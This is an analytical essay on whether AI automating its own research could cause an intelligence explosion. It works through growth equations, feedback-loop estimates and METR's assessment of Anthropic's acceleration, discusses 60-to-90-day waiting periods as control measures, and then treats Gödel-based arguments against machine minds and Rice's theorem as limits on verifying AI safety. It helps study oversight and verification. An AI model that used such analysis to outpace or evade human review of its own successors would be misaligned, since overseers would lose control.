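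The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity" for this in a 1993 essay, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. In mathematics, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains, the word means a point where a function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity. Vinge mainly meant that our ways of predicting the future would break down, which could happen without anything becoming infinite.

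In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, compared self-improving AI to Fermi's pile, the first nuclear reactor. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) identified the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a system gains by using the intelligence it has to improve itself. Some of his evidence came from human evolution, in which brains grew several times larger and the benefits of further growth apparently continued to outweigh the drawbacks. But this growth came from natural selection, not from brains redesigning themselves.

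The comparison with neutrons is most useful for its arithmetic. Suppose each 1% improvement to an AI system lets it find, on average, *k* further improvements of 1%. If *k* is 0.9, one improvement leads to ten in total, and the system ends up about 10% better. If *k* stays at 1.1, the improvements never run out. A small change in how useful AI is to researchers could therefore turn a modest boost into runaway growth without anyone inventing a new kind of machine.

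This argument needs *k* to stay roughly the same from one improvement to the next, though AI need not resemble uranium in any other way. In a pile, *k* can stay steady because neutrons are all alike and have plenty of nuclei to hit. Ideas vary in difficulty, and researchers tend to find the easy ones first, so *k* may fall. Anyone who assumes a steady *k* without measuring it is open to Barnett's objection that people mistake analogies for arguments.

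Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this at length, starting in 2008. Hanson wanted to rely on abstractions that had already explained past cases, such as models of economic growth. Yudkowsky replied that in all those cases human brains had done the improving and had themselves stayed the same. Neither had data on AI systems doing AI research, because no AI system could do it yet.

### A model of growth

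A simple equation covers the possibilities. Let *C* be an AI system's capability, and suppose that

d*C*/d*t* = *aC^r*

where *a* sets the pace and *r* says how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. To solve the equation, we divide both sides by *C^r* and integrate. If *C* starts at 1, the solution for *r* = 1 is

*C* = *e^(at)*

and for any other *r* it is

*C* = [1 + (1 − *r*)*at*]^(1/(1 − *r*))

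When *r* is below 1, *C* keeps growing, but by a smaller percentage each year. When *r* is 1, the percentage stays the same. When *r* is above 1, the percentage rises, and the bracket shrinks to zero at *t* = 1/((*r* − 1)*a*). The exponent is then negative, so *C* becomes infinite at that moment. If *a* is 1 and time is in years, the results are:

| Years | *r* = ½ | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
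| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | No value |

With *r* = 2, the first doubling takes half a year, the second a quarter and the third an eighth, so infinitely many doublings fit into one year. No real process can do this. If every doubling requires at least a day, for example to train a new model, the equation is false by the ninth doubling, when *C* would have to go from 256 to 512 in 17 hours. The infinity shows that the equation must fail before the year ends, so it isn't a prediction that anything becomes infinite.

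In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted estimates of the world's population to a curve with an *r* of about 2. The curve matched many centuries of growth and predicted an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. The population's growth rate started to fall in the late 1960s, and in 2026 the world has a little over 8 billion people.

A post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, rightly argues that the growth rate of machine intelligence can't literally become infinite, but wrongly treats this as ruling out growth faster than exponential. If we multiply the right-hand side of the equation for *r* = 2 by (1 − *C*/1000), *C* levels off at 1,000, yet its proportional growth rate keeps rising until *C* reaches 500. Progress can also be fast when *r* is low. With *r* = ½ and *a* = 100, *C* grows 2,601-fold in the first year.

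### Why full automation may not be enough

Good thought that a machine able to design better machines was sufficient for an explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show why it isn't. They start from a standard economic model of research,

d*A*/d*t* = *L^λ* *A*^(1 − β)

where *A* is the efficiency of AI algorithms (the less computing power a given capability takes to train, the higher *A* is) and *L* is the amount of research labour. If λ is below 1, doubling the researchers less than doubles the discoveries. The larger β is, the faster ideas become harder to find.

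Now suppose AI systems do all the research, and the amount they do is proportional to *A*. We can then replace *L* with *A*, and the exponent becomes

*r* = λ + 1 − β

*r* is above 1 only if λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.8, *r* is 0.7, and progress gradually slows even though machines do everything. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, frame the same question in terms of the returns to software research, which must be greater than 1.

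There is also no reason to expect *r* to stay constant. Suppose training a model has two necessary stages of 50 hours each, and AI makes one of them a hundred times faster. The total falls from 100 hours to 50.5, so training is less than twice as fast, and further progress on that stage can save at most another half hour. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt".

Computing power could be a bottleneck of this kind, because researchers have to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside its final training runs. A million AI researchers would be much less useful if they had to queue for the same chips. Economists have tried to measure how far extra labour can replace extra experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

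Easy ideas may run out too. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks only the low apples. People have measured the effort of finding improvements in one small case, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements made the training 33 times faster, and that each 1% took about 16 hours of human work. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, then let six AI models work on a version that people had already optimised heavily. The models could spend up to $10,000 but contributed little. This was a hard test, because people had already found most of the easy improvements.

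### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities, and we can call the product the strength of the loop, *s*. The first is how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster. The second is how much each gain in capability adds to research effort. The third is how much capability rises when algorithms improve. If *s* is above 1, progress accelerates even when nobody adds people or chips.

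They set the first quantity to 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. They set the third to 6.5, which means that doubling the efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. The loop then sustains itself if one more point on the index makes research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

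Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is 9%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a model the company released in February 2025. Over roughly that period, Anthropic's engineers went from seeing no clear benefit from AI to reporting that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, so *s* is about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the gain, but that the loop is getting stronger.

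The estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. Another published figure is that algorithms improve tenfold each year, instead of threefold. If we used that figure and changed nothing else, the first quantity would be 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. A note from METR (2026), where two of the economists work, calls the calibration "very loose" and says that a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out.

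The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he says that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a gap that wide would mean AI had made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, rather than four times. That could be true, since technical workers in a METR survey put their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times, and people tend to overestimate such gains. Naam adds that he could be wrong and that better data are needed.

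Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and their co-authors are more alarmed in a paper of 28 September 2026. According to the summary in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and automation could add the equivalent of millions. They think this could compress years of progress into months, and that preliminary evidence suggests the loop could overcome diminishing returns. The effect of adding researchers depends on λ and on how many chips they have, so their number matters less than it seems to. But Hinton and his co-authors claim only that an explosion could happen, which Cunningham and colleagues don't deny. The paper also recommends that governments make companies report how they divide their research spending and how fast their models improve, which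 are among the figures the economists lack.

### Anthropic's progress in 2026

GovAI also cites an Anthropic index, according to which AI systems did 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. This is a big increase, but the index measures AI's share of the work, not the speed of research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast.

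Anthropic said in a public document in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2.

Newer evidence has overtaken that statement. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and concluded in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The figure varies a good deal with the method, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out:

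| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (range 1.3 to 3) |
| Anthropic's version of the capabilities index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Other companies' models included | 1.4 |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It attributes roughly 80% of the change to AI, though with great uncertainty. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. New methods can also cause accelerations. Epoch AI found that an earlier acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and that this acceleration didn't appear on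 one of four measures.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing it would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

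Even a certain doubling wouldn't show that the loop sustains itself. Suppose that people and chips alone would make capabilities grow at a steady rate *x*. The feedback adds *s* times the actual rate *g*, so *g* = *x* + *sg*, and therefore

*g* = *x*/(1 − *s*)

This is the formula for Fermi's pile before it reached a *k* of 1, with growth rates in place of neutrons. An *s* of 0.5 eventually doubles the rate, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to an *s* between about 0.2 and 0.7. (These figures assume there was no feedback in the earlier period, which is only roughly true.) The formula holds only for a steady *s* below 1, so we can't use it to prove that *s* is below 1. But a loop at half the required strength could explain everything METR found.

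It is also a reason for concern, because the multiplier rises steeply near the threshold. An *s* of 0.8 makes progress five times as fast, and an *s* of 0.9 makes it ten times as fast. In principle, researchers could copy Fermi by plotting *x*/*g* as models improve to see whether it is heading for zero. But Fermi's layers were much alike, and his team could count neutrons after each one. For AI we have roughly one measurement, with a wide margin of error, and the next generation of models may not affect research in the same way as the last.

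Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company said in a stock market filing on 10 November that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it has observed from current models.

### Control rods and waiting periods

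At the end of November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compared the wait to a reactor's control rod. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself.

A waiting period mainly lengthens the time between generations, so it resembles delayed neutrons more than a control rod, which lowers *k*. When uranium-235 splits, about 0.65% of the neutrons come out late, by a fraction of a second to a minute or more. Fermi's pile first ran with a *k* of about 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled roughly every two minutes. If none had been delayed, the number would have doubled in a second or two, too fast for anyone to push in a rod by hand.

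A 60-day wait would similarly limit a company to about six generations of models a year, however quickly AI could build them. Each generation could still be much more capable than the last, so the wait is useful only if people can examine a model during it and are willing to stop if they don't like what they find. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that the company keeps to its own 14-day wait, and that safety research is exempt while Anthropic decides what qualifies.

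## Gödel's theorem and the claim that minds outdo machines

Forecasts of runaway AI progress assume that machines can do the work of human researchers. Some people think Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem rules this out, at least for mathematics, by showing that every machine will miss some truth of arithmetic that a person can see. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if this argument succeeds, the human mind is not a computer and no computer could have all of our mental abilities.

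### The two theorems

A formal system consists of axioms, which are its starting statements, and rules for deriving further statements, its theorems. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as J. Barkley Rosser improved it in 1936, has three hypotheses:

- The system is *effectively axiomatised*. A mechanical procedure can decide whether any statement is an axiom and whether any step follows the rules, so a computer could list the theorems one by one.
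- It contains enough arithmetic. Seven simple axioms about zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication are sufficient.
- It is *consistent*, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation.

The theorem is that any such system leaves some statement in its own language neither proved nor disproved. The second theorem is that such a system can't prove its own consistency. (The usual proofs of the second theorem need slightly more arithmetic, and some care about how the system expresses its consistency.)

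The first theorem can fail if any one of these hypotheses is dropped. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so it leaves nothing undecided. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication settles every statement in its language. The set of all true statements about whole numbers is consistent and settles every statement about them, but no mechanical procedure can determine which statements belong to it.

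Gödel's proof gives every formula and every proof a code number. For example, let "0" have the code 1 and "=" the code 2, and use these codes as powers of successive prime numbers. The formula "0 = 0" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹, or 90, and anyone can recover it by factorising 90. Facts about proofs then become facts about numbers, which the system can handle. Gödel constructed a sentence *G* for which the system proves that

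*G* is true if and only if no number is the code of a proof of *G*

Suppose the system proved *G*. That proof would have a code number, and the system could confirm by calculation that the number codes a proof of *G*. It would then also prove that *G* is false, which would make it inconsistent. So a consistent system doesn't prove *G*. No number codes a proof of *G*, and *G* is therefore true. (To show that the system doesn't disprove *G* either, Gödel needed an assumption slightly stronger than consistency. Rosser avoided it with a more complicated sentence.)

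This reasoning shows only that *if* the system is consistent, *G* is true. The system can prove that conditional statement. If it could also prove its own consistency, it would prove *G*, which a consistent system can't do. A consistent system therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is the second theorem.

Gödel's theorem is about what a particular system can derive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* corrects the common belief that he showed some truths can never be proved. Anyone can add a system's Gödel sentence, *G*, as an axiom, and the new system then proves *G* in one line, although it has a Gödel sentence of its own. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that certain sequences of numbers, which can grow enormously, always eventually reach zero. Logicians showed in 1982 that the usual axioms of arithmetic can't prove this, but Goodstein had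 used stronger methods. Gerhard Gentzen similarly used a principle that goes beyond the usual axioms of arithmetic to prove in 1936 that those axioms are consistent.

The misreading is partly true. The standard axioms of set theory are more than enough for ordinary mathematics, but if they are consistent, some truths of arithmetic can't be proved even from them. Proving those truths would require new axioms, which mathematicians might not accept.

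### Lucas's argument

The best-known argument against machines comes from the philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, divides it into four steps, which are roughly as follows:

1. A machine follows a finite set of definite rules, so the statements it can assert are the theorems of some formal system.
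2. A machine that is equivalent to the mind must be able to assert truths of arithmetic.
3. If the machine is consistent, its system has a Gödel sentence *G*, which the machine can't assert.
4. A person can see that *G* is true.

Lucas therefore concludes that no machine is equivalent to the mind. He allows that a machine may beat people at nearly everything else, because a single difference is enough to show that they aren't the same. An engineer could add *G* to the machine, but the improved machine would have a new Gödel sentence. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which a mechanist, someone who thinks the mind is a machine, names any machine, and Lucas then names a truth that it can't prove.

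Krajewski finds the first step the least controversial. With unlimited time and memory, neural networks and parallel processors can compute only what simpler computers can. The step is harder to justify for programs that withdraw earlier claims, since the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to them. Lucas thought he could still find a Gödel sentence for such a machine if it added and dropped axioms by definite rules. But the statements it never withdraws may form a set that no program can list, and then the system isn't effectively axiomatised.

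The argument also has to be about what an idealised person could prove with unlimited time and paper. A real person asserts only a finite number of statements in a lifetime, and a machine could print them all.

### Can a person see that the sentence is true?

Putnam made the most important objection in 1960. We can see that *G* is true if the system is consistent, but the machine can prove this conditional too. To do better than the machine, we have to know that its system is consistent, which Gödel's proof doesn't establish.

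For example, take a machine whose axioms are the usual ones for arithmetic plus Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody has proved or disproved the conjecture. If it is true, all the axioms are true, so the system is consistent and its Gödel sentence is true. If it is false, a calculation from the usual axioms proves that some even number is a counterexample, so the system is inconsistent. It then proves every statement, including its Gödel sentence, which is therefore false. Someone who could always see whether a machine's Gödel sentence is true could settle Goldbach's conjecture just by looking at this machine.

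Krajewski gives a real example, the set theory that W. V. Quine proposed in 1937. In 2020 it was still an open question whether the theory was consistent, and thinking about Gödel's proof could not answer it. A long and difficult proof by Randall Holmes, which Sky Wilshaw finished checking with a computer in 2024, established that the theory is consistent.

Lucas later replied that it was up to the mechanist to vouch for the machine. He would ask the mechanist whether the machine can prove its own Gödel sentence, *G*. If it can, it is inconsistent and a poor model of the mind. An inconsistent system proves everything, so if the machine can't prove *G*, it must be consistent and *G* is true. But a mechanist who proposed the Goldbach machine couldn't answer Lucas's question.

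No program can list all the consistent machines and no others. If one could, a second program could list those machines' Gödel sentences. These are all true, so the second program would itself be a consistent machine, and its own Gödel sentence would be on its list. But a consistent machine can't list its own Gödel sentence. Krajewski concludes that if Lucas expects the mechanist always to know which machines are consistent, Lucas is assuming what he set out to prove, that people have an ability no machine has.

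Krajewski also proves a more general result. Suppose someone has a mechanical rule for answering mechanists. Given any consistent machine, the rule produces a statement that the machine doesn't list. Given an inconsistent machine, the rule may or may not produce a statement. The statements the rule produces must then be inconsistent when taken together. If they were consistent, a machine that listed exactly those statements would also be consistent, and the rule would have to produce a statement that isn't on the list. That is impossible, because the list contains every statement the rule produces.

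Finding *G* from a description of a machine is mechanical, and a computer can do it as well as a logician. Lucas could say that he doesn't follow a mechanical rule, and he did claim that his style of arguing can't be completely specified. But if he relies on some further ability that isn't mechanical, he is again assuming his conclusion. Krajewski's result shows only that this argument against people being machines fails, not that people are machines.

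Lucas's argument does refute one kind of mechanist, someone who names a machine, claims to be equivalent to it, and can prove that it is consistent. This mechanist can prove a sentence that the machine can't, so the two are not equivalent.

### Are people consistent?

Putnam also suggested that people might be inconsistent machines, in which case Gödel's theorem would not apply to them. Lucas replies that our contradictions are mistakes, like a machine's occasional malfunctions, and that we correct them when we notice them. He adds that sane people won't assert just anything, whereas an inconsistent system can prove any statement.

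That is a fair description of most people, but it doesn't rule out a deeper inconsistency. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from logical axioms before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. During those years Frege didn't assert absurdities such as 0 = 1. A large program can likewise run well for years with a bug, as long as nobody enters the data that triggers it.

Lucas admits that an inconsistency could still turn up in arithmetic, and says that mathematicians would then change their axioms. He argues that Gödel's second theorem rules out only a formal proof of our consistency, so we may still assert it on informal grounds. He also argues that we must assume we are consistent to think at all. I think he is very likely right about that, but a programmer could build the same assumption into a machine, so making it doesn't distinguish people from machines.

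### A program that nobody understands

Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that a person could be a machine without being able to find out which one. Krajewski illustrates this with Luke, a robot descended from many generations of self-reproducing robots and exactly as good at mathematics as Lucas. Luke's program is too complex for anyone to tell whether it is consistent, so Lucas can't tell whether Luke's Gödel sentence is true. Luke is in the same position regarding Lucas, and might be just as tempted to conclude that robots are superior.

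The physicist Roger Penrose tried to rule out such cases in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) by requiring that a system be *sound*, meaning that everything it proves is true. Soundness is stronger than consistency. If arithmetic is consistent, it can't disprove the false statement "arithmetic is inconsistent", so adding that statement as an axiom gives a system that is consistent but not sound.

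Penrose argued that mathematicians don't rely on any procedure that they could know to be sound, since they could then see the truth of its Gödel sentence. Krajewski accepts this. Penrose also thought it implausible that they rely on a procedure they can't understand, because mathematics proceeds by simple and obvious steps. Putnam replied in 1995 that someone could have a program's complete text and still not understand what it does. This happens easily with neural networks, since engineers can print every parameter without being able to tell what the network will assert. The steps mathematicians write down may be obvious even if the process in the brain that finds them is not.

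The logician Solomon Feferman found several mistakes in Penrose's second book. One was the claim that any consistent system stays consistent if we add the statement that it is consistent. The system above with the false axiom is a counterexample, because it proves its own inconsistency. Penrose replied that his main argument didn't depend on the mistakes, and Krajewski agrees that they can be corrected.

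Chalmers (1995, *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*) found a second argument in the same book and thought it more interesting. Suppose a mathematician knows that her methods are sound and that they are equivalent to a system *T*. She can infer that *T* is sound without examining its axioms. If she adds the true statement "my methods are equivalent to *T*", she knows that the larger system is also sound, and therefore consistent. But everything she can prove on these assumptions is a theorem of that system, so the system proves its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

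At least one of her assumptions must be false. Penrose rejects the equivalence with *T*, but as Krajewski explains, Chalmers showed that a contradiction arises even without it. Suppose the mathematician has proved that she is consistent, and consider a sentence that is true if and only if she can't prove it. If she could prove it, she could also prove that she can, and she would contradict herself. She has proved that she never does, so she can conclude that she can't prove the sentence. But that is the same as proving it. No machine comes into this reasoning, so denying that she is one doesn't remove the contradiction. It is better to give up the claim that she can prove her own consistency. (The reasoning does assume that "what she can prove" has a precise meaning, which is doubtful for a real person.)

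### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel believed that the mind is not a machine, but he didn't think his theorem proved it. In a 1951 lecture he concluded only that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are Diophantine problems that no human could ever solve. A Diophantine problem asks whether an equation has whole-number solutions, as *x*² = 2*y*² + 1 does with *x* = 3 and *y* = 2.

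Gödel concluded that the mind surpasses every machine, or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve, or both. He assumed that people are fundamentally consistent. If a machine can produce everything that people could ever prove, then its Gödel sentence is true but nobody can prove it. Logicians can translate that sentence into the claim that a particular equation has no whole-number solutions, so people can never settle whether the equation has any. If no machine can produce everything that people could ever prove, the mind surpasses every machine.

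Gödel rejected the idea of unsolvable problems because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought human reason would be irrational if it asked questions it could not answer. He held this as a philosophical conviction and had not proved it. He told the logician Hao Wang that a machine equivalent to mathematical intuition might exist, and that people might even discover it by experiment, but that nobody could prove the equivalence.

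### Accurate, trusted and human-level

A recent theorem makes a more limited claim about AI. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. Their definitions are stricter than ordinary usage:

| Term | Definition in the theorem | Ordinary meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Never makes a false claim, but may answer "don't know" | Rarely wrong |
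| Trusted | Some group of people assume that it is accurate | People rely on it, often with some checks |
| Human-level | Has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution | About as good as a capable person |

In the simplest version of the proof, a system *A* checks whether programs always stop, and it always gives an answer. The program *P* runs *A* on *P*, then runs forever if *A* answers that *P* always stops, and stops at once if *A* answers anything else. If *A* is accurate, it can't answer that *P* always stops, because that answer would be false. Therefore *P* always stops. People who trust *A* to be accurate can follow this reasoning and reach that conclusion, but *A* can't give it as an answer. The full proof also covers systems that answer at random or sometimes never answer.

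Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result in two ways that bring it closer to practice. First, even if the system may give probabilities that are off by up to 0.25, there is a program that stops with a probability of at least 99% on which the system always abstains. This version assumes that the system itself always stops. Second, the result extends to questions with a time limit. For any number of steps, there is a program that people who trust the system can show will run longer, but the system must answer "don't know" unless it takes nearly that many steps itself.

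The people in this proof have an advantage because the definition of trust lets them assume that *A* is accurate, whether or not they have good reason to. The system could print the same short proof, but it would have to end with "if *A* is accurate, *P* always stops", while the people can drop the "if". If their trust is mistaken and *A* outputs that *P* always stops, then *P* runs forever and their conclusion is false. Putnam made the same objection to Lucas, but Panigrahy and Sharan state the assumption openly and call it crucial. They also say that, unlike Lucas and Penrose, they aren't trying to separate human reasoning from every possible AI system.

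The definition of "human-level" is the furthest from ordinary usage, as we can see by applying it to a person. Suppose Alice, who never makes a false claim, is given *P*'s question, and silence counts as a refusal to answer. If she said that *P* will stop, she would be wrong, so she can't say it. But Bob, who trusts her, can prove that *P* will stop. By this definition, then, Alice isn't capable of human-level reasoning. The theorem is about programs, but this reasoning doesn't depend on what Alice is made of. Because the definition excludes every accurate and trusted person, it is a poor guide to whether an AI system could do a person's job.

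Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They suggest that questions about programs that call the system itself may come up in practice. This is plausible, since programmers already ask AI systems to review such code. But the difficulty arises only when the program uses the system's verdict to do something that makes the verdict wrong.

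### What AI proofs show

Many people who cite Gödel have never heard of these details and simply mean that machines follow rules and so can't have mathematical insight. The evidence is now against this claim. In July 2025, AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That is enough for a gold medal. The contest's coordinators graded DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI had former medallists grade its own.

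In January 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with little human help, found a proof for a problem about factorials posed by Paul Erdős. Another AI system, Aristotle, rewrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the proof passed. This check doesn't depend on the system that found the proof, but it can't show that the formal statement is the one Erdős had in mind. Mathematicians had to judge that, because his wording was unclear. AI companies have since announced many more results, but a company's announcement alone is weaker evidence than a proof that has passed both checks.

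People used to say that this kind of work required insight. But it doesn't refute Lucas, who never denied that a machine could find difficult proofs. Lean is a formal system with a Gödel sentence, and if Lean is consistent, no AI system confined to Lean's rules can prove that sentence. Mathematicians who believe the sentence do so because they believe that Lean is consistent, and an AI system could believe the sentence for the same reason.

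## Undecidability and the claim that AI cannot be verified as safe

Panigrahy and Sharan's program *P* runs a checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Alan Turing used the same trick in 1936 to prove that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. People who argue that nobody can verify an AI system as safe now often rely on Turing's result as well as Gödel's. Turing's is a better starting point because it is about programs, and an AI system is a program.

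### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Turing first needed an exact definition of a program. A Turing machine has a finite list of instructions and an unlimited tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol. At each step it reads a symbol, writes one and moves one square left or right. It would be very slow, but as far as anyone knows it can compute anything any computer can.

The halting problem is to determine whether any given program eventually stops on a given input. Suppose a program *H* could always do this correctly. We could then write a program *D* that uses *H* to predict whether *D* itself will stop, and then does the opposite. *H* would be wrong about *D* either way, so *H* can't exist.

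In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to nearly every question about what programs do. A property is *semantic* if it depends only on what output a program gives for each input. It is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem is that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property. "Never outputs a password" is such a property. "Has fewer than 1,000 lines" is not semantic, and a computer can easily check it.

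The proof shows that a perfect safety checker would solve the halting problem. Let us count a program that runs forever without any output as safe, and let *B* be some unsafe program. For any program *M* and input *w*, we can write a program *T* that does the following:

1. Run *M* on *w* and ignore the result.
2. Run *B* on whatever input *T* received.

If *M* stops, *T* goes on to behave exactly like *B*, so it is unsafe. If *M* never stops, *T* never reaches the second step, so it is safe. Someone who could tell whether *T* is safe would therefore know whether *M* stops, and no procedure can tell that for every *M*. (If the silent program lacks the property in question, we choose a *B* that has it, and the rest of the proof is the same.)

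*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) uses this theorem and several related ones to argue that no algorithm can certify the safety of an AGI "infallibly, completely, and tractably". An infallible checker never certifies an unsafe system, a complete one certifies every safe system, and a tractable one finishes in a reasonable time. The paper uses "AGI" to mean a system that can compute anything a Turing machine can and can keep modifying itself.

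### All programs and one program

Rice's theorem is about procedures that must work for all programs. For example, no procedure can decide for every program whether it prints only even numbers, but a program that reads a whole number *n* and prints 2*n* obviously prints only even numbers.

In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) argues that no AI agent can calculate how far ahead it can predict in *arbitrary* chaotic environments. He then drops the same quantifier and concludes that self-verification "inevitably" degrades. But in a particular environment the calculation may be easy. For example, if an error of one millionth doubles at every step, it stays below a tenth for 16 steps.

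Some individual programs are hard to judge. Nobody knows whether a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and stops if it finds one, will ever stop, even though computers have checked the conjecture up to 4 × 10¹⁸. We can also write a program that searches for a contradiction in set theory and does something terrible if it finds one. If set theory is consistent, this program is safe, but by Gödel's second theorem nobody can prove its safety from the axioms of set theory. So for any fixed set of axioms, there are safe programs whose safety nobody can prove from those axioms. Designers can avoid this problem by not building systems whose safety depends on such questions.

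A checker may also answer "unknown". Many programming languages have checkers like this. They reject any program that might add a word to a number, even if the faulty line would never run. They therefore reject some harmless programs, which programmers usually rewrite without much trouble.

No checker that never certifies an unsafe program can eventually certify every safe one. If one could, we could run it on *T* while also running *M* on *w*. If *M* stops, we will see it stop. If it doesn't, *T* is safe and the checker will eventually certify it. Either way we would learn whether *M* stops, which would solve the halting problem, and no program can do that. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), a paper on gatekeeping AI agents, states a limit of this kind in its title. How much the limit matters depends on whether the checker misses programs that anyone wants.

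Researchers can measure how often a sound checker declines to certify a case. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) includes a certificate about how sensitive a text's numerical representation is to edits, which is valid only if a certain inequality holds. On a public collection of questions, the inequality held for 98–100% of long paragraphs but only 20–30% of short queries written to cause trouble. A sound checker may still be of little use if it declines most of the difficult cases.

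### A kernel with a proof

The kernel of an operating system controls how other programs use the computer's memory and devices. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that a kernel called seL4, with about 8,700 lines of C code, does exactly what its specification requires. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, and a computer checked every step. The project took roughly 20 person-years.

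Rice's theorem alone does not show that nobody can verify a particular AI system. If it did, nobody could have verified the seL4 kernel either, since seL4 is written in C, a general programming language, and correct behaviour is a non-trivial semantic property.

But success with seL4 doesn't show that verifying an AI system is feasible. Klein's team designed the kernel with the proof in mind, whereas a language model's parameters come from training and nobody chose them to be easy to reason about. A proof also needs an exact specification, which the team had for seL4 but nobody has for "never helps anyone do serious harm". Even seL4's proof assumes that the hardware works correctly.

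### Machines that halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no program can check every AI system. They recommend building systems from parts already proved safe and making sure the systems always stop.

A fixed neural network always halts, because it does the same finite amount of calculation for every input of a given length. Rice's proof doesn't work for such networks, since the program *T* in the proof has to run *M* for as long as *M* takes, and a network with a fixed number of operations can't do that. If the network's input has *L* bits, someone could in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs and judge every output.

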